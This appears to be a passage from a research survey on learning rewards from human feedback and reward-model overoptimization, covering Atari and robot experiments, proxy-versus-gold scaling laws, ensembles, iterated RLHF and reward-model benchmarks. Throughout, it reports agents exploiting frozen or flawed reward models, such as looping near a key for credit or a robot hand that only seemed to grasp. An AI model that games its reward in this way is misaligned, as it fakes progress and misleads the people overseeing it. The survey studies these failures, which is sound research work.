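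The standard robot tasks raised a milder version of the same problem. Their programmed rewards penalize large forces at the joints. Labelers watching a video can't see those forces and couldn't have taught the penalty, so Christiano and colleagues removed it. Outside a benchmark, developers can't drop part of the goal just because labelers can't see it.

### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons teach an agent little if it never does anything worth comparing. In exploration-heavy games such as Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that moves at random almost never reaches a reward. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore first trained each agent to imitate a few games played by an expert tester. The agent then trained on a reward model for 50 million steps, with 6,800 comparisons on the full schedule, mostly from a simulated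 labeler. In some runs the researchers also created labels automatically by assuming that any clip of the expert was better than any clip of the early agent.

With only about 1,000 comparisons, this method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons without demonstrations made no progress. The table gives average game scores for the expert, for agents trained on the learned reward with the full schedule and automatic labels, and for agents trained with the same algorithm on the true score.

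| Game | Expert | Learned reward | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The comparison in the last two columns favors the true score, which gives feedback at every step, while the labels covered less than 1% of steps. Even so, the learned reward did better in Pong and Private Eye and reached 60–80% of the true-score result in four other games.

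Seaquest was the worst case. The player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, and the agent never learned to surface. One reason was that the setup gave the agent only a small penalty for running out of air. Another was that comparisons do not convey the size of a reward. A simulated labeler gives the same answer whether two clips earn 10 and 11 points or 10 and 100. Disagreement among human labelers carries some of this information, but the simulated labeler always picks the higher score, so its answers carry none. The reward model therefore undervalued bringing divers to the surface relative to shooting enemies.

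Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. Human labels worked better than simulated ones in Beamrider, clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about as well in most other games. The contractors mislabeled 5–10% of pairs, which mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge. A larger problem was that they tried to coach the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game score has no such penalty, and the agent became passive. In Breakout and Pong they valued hitting the ball above scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

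### What happened when the reward model stopped learning

In the most important test for later work, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though having a finished reward model from the first step should have made training easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the reward model's score rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

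Without the game score, the researchers would have seen only the predicted reward rising. The score also let them identify the cause. When an agent trained on human labels plays badly, the labelers may have made mistakes or wanted something other than points, the reward model may have learned their choices poorly, or the agent may have failed to collect the predicted reward. Labels simulated from the score rule out both problems with the labelers. If the predicted reward is also rising, the agent is collecting it successfully, so the fault must lie in the reward model.

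The faults arose partly because each label covers a whole clip of 1.7 seconds, which gives the reward model little information about which moment earned the points. Ibarz and colleagues found that the model's scores followed the game's more closely over 1,000 steps than over the 25 steps of a clip, and that agents could exploit this imprecision in some games. For example, a reward model might give credit for approaching a key as well as for picking it up. This error is harmless when an agent plays normally, but another agent may discover that it can keep collecting credit by stepping toward the key and back again.

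Before it was frozen, each of the three reward models had been used to train one agent successfully, while people or a program corrected errors. This showed that the model was accurate enough for the behavior the first agent tried, but not that another agent could safely train on the finished model.

Continued labeling fixed these loopholes because an exploit that earns a high predicted reward soon takes up much of the agent's play and so appears in the clips sent for comparison. The labeler prefers the other clip, and the predicted reward for the exploit falls. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen, although the game score sometimes dipped temporarily during ordinary training too.

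The repair is slower for rare behavior. Human contractors labeled a new batch about every six hours, after roughly 1.2 million steps of play, and the schedule implies an average of about 150 pairs of clips per batch. If an exploit fills 1% of the agent's play, there is a 95% chance that at least one of those 300 clips starts during it. If it fills 0.1%, the chance is 26%. In a game, the agent does no harm during a delay of some hours. The exploit also has to look bad in a short clip for the contractors to catch it, so the grasping robot would have passed every batch.

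### Robot reward models in 2026

Robotics researchers still train agents on learned rewards, but many now want a single reward model that works for many robots and tasks. They usually start from a vision-language model, a network that takes both video and text as input, and get most of the training labels without having people compare clips.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) paired recordings of successful robots with instructions that the robots had not carried out. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes an example of failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. The paper's model rates each attempt from 1 to 5. On 2,831 test examples whose ratings a person had checked, it was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.69 for the much larger GPT-5 mini. But on recordings of one two-armed robot, it was off by 1.39 points.

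In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built comparisons from a dataset of more than a million recordings, ranking an expert's attempt above a failed one and a video played forward above one partly rewound. They cut all clips to the same number of frames so that the model could not use length as a sign of quality. They also pointed out that a reward model in use often has to score failures unlike anything in its training data, the difficulty that produced the endless rallies in Pong.

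Such models are less impressive at matching human opinion. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared their model with human ratings on 1,000 test examples, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.42 when the model scored single attempts and 0.55 when it compared pairs. The earlier RoboReward model of the same size reached 0.38 and 0.49. Even at 0.55, the model's judgments account for only about 30% of the variation in the human rankings. Disagreement among people may explain some of the rest.

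The advantage of pairs is consistent with Christiano and colleagues' 2017 finding that comparisons were much easier to learn from than scores on the robot tasks. Wang and colleagues also found that RoboReward's scores agreed with its direct comparisons of the same attempts only 57% of the time. They raised agreement to 72% in their own model by editing the training scores to fit the pairwise labels. Their labels came from GPT-5 mini, so the new model may share GPT-5 mini's mistakes. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing can also change the reward for the same recorded attempt.

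A reward model with modest accuracy can still be useful for training. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks that their reward model had not seen. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, and success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%. When a person gave the rewards instead, the arm succeeded 75% and 90% of the time. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so on the monkey task the person's rewards led to 15 successes and the model's to 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

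In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out examples and the success of the robot trained on it. This suggests that held-out accuracy is more useful than the Atari results would imply. But the comparison included an untrained model and several partly trained ones, so the differences in accuracy were large. The correlation is weaker evidence that held-out accuracy can help choose between two good reward models, or predict how either would hold up under much longer training. The real robot arm trained for 6,000 steps on a reward model that received no new labels, while the Atari agents that exploited their frozen reward models trained for 50 million.

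## Optimizing against a simulated judge, 2022–2026

Written answers, unlike Atari games, have no programmed score to show when a frozen reward model has failed. To learn how far a policy can train against a reward model before its answers get worse, a team would have to pay for human ratings at many points in each run, and again for every size of reward model it compared. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human labelers. Several later teams have reused their design.

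### A large reward model in place of people

The simulated judge was a reward model with 6 billion parameters that Ouyang and colleagues had trained for InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They produced 100,000 comparisons by taking pairs of answers to the same prompt and marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The proxies approximated the gold model's preferences, as an ordinary reward model approximates people's.

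The team then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. The optimization never used the gold score, so comparing the two scores shows how much of the apparent progress was real. Both scores are set to 0 for the untrained policy, and a gold gain of 1 is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

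The gold score typically rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues found a formula for each method of optimization. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold gain R is

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how quickly the gain grows and β how strongly further optimization eats into it. The researchers fitted both constants to their data, separately for each method. (This β is not the strength of the KL penalty, for which the same letter stood earlier.)

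Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.2. The best-of-n gain then peaks at 1.25, when d = α/(2β) = 2.5. That value of d corresponds to 6.25 nats, or an n of about 1,400.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

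Sixteen samples already achieve about four-fifths of the possible gain, and overshooting the peak by a factor of 40 reduces the gain only slightly. The whole gain disappears at d = 5, but reaching that point would take 200 billion answers to one prompt. Best-of-n would require too much compute long before then.

Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because a trained policy uses the same compute to write an answer however far it has moved from its starting point. Its gain peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and disappears at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, also invented, the gain peaks at 1.8 at about 20 nats and disappears at about 150. A training run can easily go that far. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula must fail very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

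The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted gold scores up to n = 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. They also warn against comparing best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal KL, since reinforcement learning uses far more KL to reach the same result. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

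### What moved the curve

Larger proxies withstood more optimization. Both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's parameter count, and under reinforcement learning Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for all sizes and let only β fall as size increased. Small changes in β have a large effect. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

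More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not improve it. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whether they reached that loss through size or more data. If that held generally, developers could judge a reward model's robustness without optimizing against it, but later experiments with human labels, described below, are evidence against it.

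When the researchers replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion, the larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is mildly encouraging for a scheme in which each agent is stronger than the last, since a more capable policy might be expected to find a proxy's faults sooner. But the researchers tried only two sizes, and they did not think either model could deliberately manipulate a reward model. They expected that their formulas might break down for models that can.

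The KL penalty, though widely used, did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. It only slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point, and stopping training early would have had the same effect on the gold score. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

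### Why quality falls instead of leveling off

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, and that both follow normal distributions. Someone who picks answers with high proxy scores picks partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

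points of gold score. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent progress is real. That is disappointing, but the gold score still never goes down, however hard the selection.

A decline requires errors that grow as the answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this stops helping. They suspect that such errors account for most of the β term and that ordinary noise accounts for the shortfall in α. The noise effect is called regressional Goodhart and the other extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A developer can allow for noise by discounting the score. The remedies for extremal errors are to stop optimizing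 in time or to collect labels on the new kind of answer.

### How much the simulation shows about people

The main limitation of the design is that the gold judge is itself a model, which in some ways makes the task too easy for the proxies. The gold model's labels never contradict each other, and it is the same kind of network as the proxies, so its preferences should be easier for them to learn than those of people who disagree with one another. If reward models fail under optimization even here, they are unlikely to do better with human labels.

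The gold and proxy models may also share mistakes, since both started from GPT-3 models. If both overrate a confident tone, confident nonsense will score as progress. Gao and colleagues list such correlation among the reasons their results might not transfer. They also point out that the design leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what they want. In such a simulation, the judges' approval of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object would have been treated as correct.

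A third problem is that heavily optimized answers, on the falling part of the curve, are as unlike the gold model's training data as the proxy's, so the gold model's scores for them may be too high or too low. No person read the answers to check. The simulated peak might therefore come earlier or later than the point where human readers would have started to find the answers worse.

The shape of the curve is more trustworthy than any of its numbers. Human ratings of summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' study rose and fell in the same way, and Gao and colleagues also got similar-looking curves for a system that answers questions using a web browser. But the constants α and β describe how well one network imitates another, so a developer could not rely on values from a simulation to decide when to stop training on human feedback.

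### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models trained from different random starts may not overrate the same answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with a simulated judge in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the initial values of the last layer and the order of the data. They then combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

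Suppose that four proxies give one answer a score of 1 and a fifth gives it 6, while all five give a second answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher average, 2 to 1.5, but the lower minimum, 1 to 1.5. Subtracting a penalty of half the variance from each average reduces the first answer's score to 0 and leaves the second's at 1.5.

In some experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among labelers. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, neither of the two cautious methods overoptimized, with or without flipped labels, but the plain average did when labels were flipped. Compared with using a single proxy, the final gold score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with flipped ones.

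Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The cautious methods reduced it, but the researchers had to add a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. With a single proxy they needed a penalty of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. The penalty was therefore more useful than Gao and colleagues had found, but as a supplement to the cautious methods.

Running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a single network with three scoring layers did about as well against a simulated judge as three separate reward models. This is convenient but slightly worrying, because three layers on a shared network are likely to make similar mistakes, so the separate reward models may not have differed much either.

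Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied this problem directly, using human preferences instead of simulated ones. They pretrained T5, an open language model from Google, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times for every task, which produced 25 reward models of each size per task. Models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest ones agreed with people on 71.4% of pairs of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as a policy was trained against one of them.

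These results show why a reward model with good held-out accuracy can still produce a bad policy. Human comparisons determine how the model should score outputs like those in the data, but they don't determine its scores on other outputs, which depend partly on chance details of pretraining. Two reward models can therefore be equally accurate on the same test and still produce policies that behave differently.

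The outputs a reward model scored highest scored higher under models that shared its pretraining than under models that didn't. Agreement between models with the same pretraining is therefore weak evidence of quality. Accordingly, an ensemble of five separately pretrained reward models worked better than an ensemble of five that differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than a single model.

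Even the more varied ensembles failed to correct some faults. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for general summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chat assistants fell back on stock answer formats. Every member of an ensemble rewarded these habits, so combining their scores did not correct them. Shared errors of this kind also limit voting among evaluators in a hierarchy. Here the models shared them despite separate pretraining because all had learned from the same preference data.

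Both teams found that ensembles help, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Coste and colleagues nearly eliminated overoptimization as measured by a gold model, but their results would not have shown a fault that the gold model shared with the proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues also used models for most of their measurements (a larger T5 reward model and a general-purpose language model), but they read the outputs and described what had gone wrong.

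Ensembles also have a technical problem. Because only the gaps between scores affect the training loss, one reward model can score every answer to some prompt three points lower than the other four models do and still be just as accurate. The lowest score for that prompt would then always come from this model, so the other four would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

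### Retraining on fresh comparisons

In the Atari experiments, continued labeling had removed exploits as they appeared. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what the same practice would do for language models. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, its final gold gain should rise by

β d log k

The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, so each new set of labels helps less than the one before. The prediction assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds and that the distances can be summed. Under this prediction, new labels do not reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from noise.

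In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small open models and the 7-billion-parameter gold judge that Coste and colleagues had used. In each round, the gold judge labeled pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. After one round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. After four rounds, it stayed positive at such distances with all three methods of choosing training data. Improvements flattened after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

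Part of the benefit came from having more data, since retraining on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results. But a reward model trained only on the newest batch also did much better than the first one, which had learned from just as many comparisons, so labels on the policy's current answers were more useful than labels on its old ones. The first round may also have been unusually bad, since 1,000 comparisons is fewer than Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to learn much.

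It was also safest to start each round from the original model and train it against the newest reward model. When the researchers instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, even with a better reward model. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. The formula assumes the procedure that failed, in which the policy moves a little further each round. A developer building a hierarchy has the same reason not to start each agent as a copy of the one below it.

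Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide problems among the highest-scoring answers. At large distances, the two distributions diverged again in every round, even when their averages were close. Developers who track only the average may therefore miss the answers that further training will make common.

### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

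A developer with a fixed budget for labels needs to know when to stop optimizing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit from a simple model in which every possible response has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses and reveals nothing about any others. At best, then, the data allow someone to pick the best of 2M random draws, and the expected gain from doing so grows only as the square root of a logarithm. A policy that moves K nats from its starting point can't gain more than σ√(2K) either. Together the two limits give

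gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt.

The policy should therefore move about log(pM) nats. A shorter move leaves some of the value of the labels unused, while moving further can gain nothing more and risks overoptimizing. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, and the useful distance only from 7 nats to 13. Doubling the useful distance requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

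In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model was the judge, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxies and clean labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold gain, and a curve in log M explained 99.0%. These data barely distinguish the two, but √log M fit better for the larger proxies. Growth in proportion to M or √M fit much worse. The pattern also held when the researchers drew labels at random with probabilities based on the score gap, which changed about a third of the labels.

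The theory is deliberately crude. A real reward model learns something about unseen responses from similar ones it has seen, and the theory represents this only through the number p. Aouad and colleagues left tests with human preferences and with trained policies to future work.

### From proxy error to lost quality

The limit says how much a policy could gain, but not how much it loses when the proxy is wrong. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact expression for this. If the policy optimizes a proxy r as well as possible under a KL penalty of strength λ, then its gain in gold reward g is

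gain = Cov( g, e^(r/λ) / E[e^(r/λ)] )

where the covariance and the average E run over the starting model's own outputs. The fraction is the factor by which optimization makes each output more or less likely. The gain is large if outputs with high gold scores get large factors.

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on λ. Half of the starting model's answers are good and 49.9% are mediocre, and the proxy correctly scores these 1 and 0. The remaining 0.1% are bad, with a gold score of −3, but the proxy scores them 6. The proxy's average error across all the answers is less than 0.01 points.

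| Penalty λ | Share of bad answers | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.57 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 97% | −2.90 |

The same proxy that improves the policy under a strong penalty ruins it under a weak one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the gap between optimizing the proxy and optimizing the true reward grows as the proxy's error increases or the penalty weakens.

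They also prove that, under what they call mild assumptions, averaging n reward models brings the policy's reward closer to the ideal at a rate of 1/√n, so using four times as many models would halve the remaining gap. Averaging would not remove errors that the models share, like those in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

The formula also shows when the gold curve turns down. If gold and proxy scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, it simplifies to ρσ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores. This is a straight line in d that never falls. The curve can bend only if the scores depart from this distribution, for instance because the correlation is weaker among the highest-scoring answers. A reward model's average correlation with human judgment therefore determines only the first part of the curve.

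### Forecasting gains in human ratings

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, tried to estimate the start of the curve, including its bend, from human ratings before any optimization takes place. Their method, called PACE, needs a few hundred outputs that at least two people have rated, along with the proxy's scores for them. It forecasts the gain in human ratings as

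gain ≈ A√K + BK

where K is again the KL divergence itself and not its square root. This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n, with A in place of α and B in place of −β, but Choi and colleagues derived it for small amounts of smooth reweighting instead of fitting it to finished runs. A depends on the correlation between the proxy and the human ratings. B measures how that relationship changes as weight moves toward outputs with high proxy scores, and if it is negative, the gains begin to level off.

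They estimated A and B on 30% of the outputs in several collections of human ratings and predicted gains on the other 70%. In most tests, the proxy was one rater's scores and the truth came from the other raters. In another, the proxy was the language model GPT-4o acting as a judge. The table gives average errors at K = 0.10, in the units of each rating scale.

| Rated outputs | Actual gain | Error, A and B | Error, A only |
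|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human proxy | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o proxy | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Translations, human proxy | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Stories, human proxy | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The forecasts were off by 4% to 17% of the actual gain. With an open reward model as the proxy for summaries, including B cut the error by 27%. A forecast that used only the reliability of the ratings did far worse, and for the GPT-4o judge it did worse than predicting no gain at all. Agreement among raters makes their ratings consistent, but it doesn't show whether a particular proxy will match those ratings. Some ordinary curve-fitting methods did as well as PACE, so PACE's main advantage is that it summarizes the forecast in two numbers.

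Unlike the simulations, most of this evidence concerns people's ratings, but it covers only very gentle optimization. Choi and colleagues checked their forecasts up to a distance of 0.10 nats, and keeping the better of two answers usually amounts to 0.19. Only four of the 2,101 best-of-n cases they examined, with n from 2 to 64, fell within the checked range. In most tests they reweighted existing outputs and did not train a policy. In the one experiment that did involve training, the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same distance, and another reward model, not a person, measured it.

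Researchers can't simply extend the forecast to stronger optimization. With the invented constants from the best-of-n example, the bend at 0.10 nats lowers the gain by only 0.02 out of 0.32, and the peak is at more than 60 times that distance. An estimate of β that was 30% too high or too low could put the calculated best n anywhere from about 110 to 940,000. Choi and colleagues' estimates of B were often less certain than that, since the range of plausible values included zero in a quarter to a half of their trials. To find where human ratings start to fall, researchers would have to collect ratings of heavily optimized answers, the expense Gao and colleagues set out to avoid.

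## Benchmarks and bias audits of chat reward models, 2024–2026

Public benchmarks are a much cheaper way to compare reward models for chat assistants than human ratings of heavily optimized answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of answers that researchers have sorted into better and worse, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters can score a current benchmark in about eight minutes. The resulting score is a form of held-out accuracy. Several teams have tested whether it predicts the quality of a policy trained against the reward model, and others have looked for faults it doesn't reveal.

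### How RewardBench 2 works

RewardBench, released in 2024, became the most widely used of these benchmarks. Reward models had to choose between two answers to each prompt, and the prompts came from tests that developers also run on finished chat models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had typed to a chatbot. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones. The reward model earns a point only if it gives the right answer the highest score, so guessing earns 25%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original.

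The final score is the unweighted average of the scores in six domains. For factuality, the team collected answers from language models, some of which were told to include subtle errors, and kept only the items on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on accuracy. For precise instruction following, they added a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" and used a program to check compliance. All four answers to such a prompt come from the same model, so that the compliant one isn't also the best written. The team checked every math item by hand. In the safety domain, only the right answer refuses the harmful request. In the focus domain, the wrong answers were written for a slightly altered version of the question.

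The sixth domain, ties, uses prompts with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow," which has seven. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones. Otherwise a policy could learn more from score differences among right answers than from the difference between right and wrong.

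| Reward model | Average | Focus | Safety | Ties | Factuality | Math | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5-72B) | 82.1 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 |
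| Malik and colleagues' best (Llama 70B) | 76.1 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 81.3 | 69.9 | 41.9 |

The Skywork model in the first row still ranked first when Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited it for biases in *One Bias After Another*. Its average of 84% with four options is strong, equivalent to about 93% with two if the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread. The reward models in earlier sections agreed with individual people only 70–75% of the time.

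The two kinds of figure measure different things. In almost every domain of RewardBench 2, a correct answer is one that is accurate, on topic or compliant with a rule. Malik and colleagues preferred these criteria to human votes because votes are subjective. A high score therefore shows that a reward model can spot a definite failure among answers from about twenty different models. It is much weaker evidence that the reward model can choose between two competent answers from one policy, which is the judgment it mostly has to make late in training.

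### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

Malik and colleagues tested their benchmark against two uses of a reward model. In the first, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open chat model, on seven tests that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the picks was 0.87. The team chose a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger ones got so many of the 16 right that picking among them was a poor test of the reward models. The correlation may therefore not hold for stronger models.

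In the second test, the team used PPO to train the same chat model against each of 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine tests. The chat model averaged 54.1 before this training. A version trained on the same preference data by a simpler method, without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. The table gives the results for 14 of the reward models. "Matched" means that the reward model came from the same line of models as the chat model and was trained on the same sort of prompts.

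| Reward model | Benchmark | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Matched | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Matched | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Matched | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Matched | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Matched | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| Matched | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Matched | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Matched | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Different model line | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
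| Different model line | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Different model line | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Different prompts | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Different prompts | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The benchmark scores of the nine matched reward models span almost 19 points, while the scores of the policies trained on them span 1.2. The reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. The correlation between benchmark score and policy score is −0.26, which is not distinguishable from zero with nine runs.

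Among the five mismatched reward models, the order is exactly reversed, and the one with the highest benchmark score in the whole experiment barely improved the policy. Yet it judged the policy's ordinary answers well, and it made the best picks of any reward model when choosing among 16 answers from the same starting model.

The team deliberately made the remaining three reward models bad by training them on reversed preferences. These models scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on the benchmark, and the policies trained on them reached 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The benchmark can therefore help rule out a very poor reward model, but above a score of about 50 it was not useful for choosing which matched model to train on. Other benchmarks were no better. Across the 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on four alternatives, so using several of them adds little.

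Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, so these figures do not show any later decline from overoptimization. The differences between reward models could be larger in a run that is not stopped at its best checkpoint. The nine tests also measure skills more than whether people like the answers.

A different training method produced a similar result. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) had reward models choose the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained chat models on those pairs. One reward model had 70 billion parameters and 96.6% accuracy on the original RewardBench, and another had 7 billion and 86.7%. Chat models that started from Llama 3 won 49.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo when trained on the larger reward model's choices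 and 49.7% when trained on the smaller one's. For chat models that started from Gemma 2, the figures were 61.5% and 58.6%, so the ten-point lead in accuracy raised the win rate by at most three points.

### Why accuracy and usefulness separate

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy's progress depends on both the reward model's accuracy and how widely it spreads its scores for the policy's answers to the same prompt.

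A simple case shows why. Suppose that a policy chooses among a fixed list of answers to one prompt, with probability π(y) for answer y, and that training adjusts a separate number for each answer that raises or lowers its probability. The push on answer y is then

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the average score of the policy's current answers. The squares of these pushes add up to no more than the variance of the scores. If the policy's answers all score nearly the same, training hardly moves, even if the reward model has put them in perfect order.

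The KL penalty also allows a less accurate reward model to train a better policy. Suppose a reward model scores three answers 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, in the correct order. It would get full marks on a benchmark, but with the penalty strength of 0.05 that Malik and colleagues used, the best possible policy favors the third answer over the first by a factor of only 1.5. A second reward model that scores the same answers 0, −0.1 and 1 gets one of the three pairs wrong, yet would train a policy that almost always gives the best answer. Multiplying every score by a constant would fix the first reward model, but not one that spreads its scores widely on easy prompts and narrowly on hard ones.

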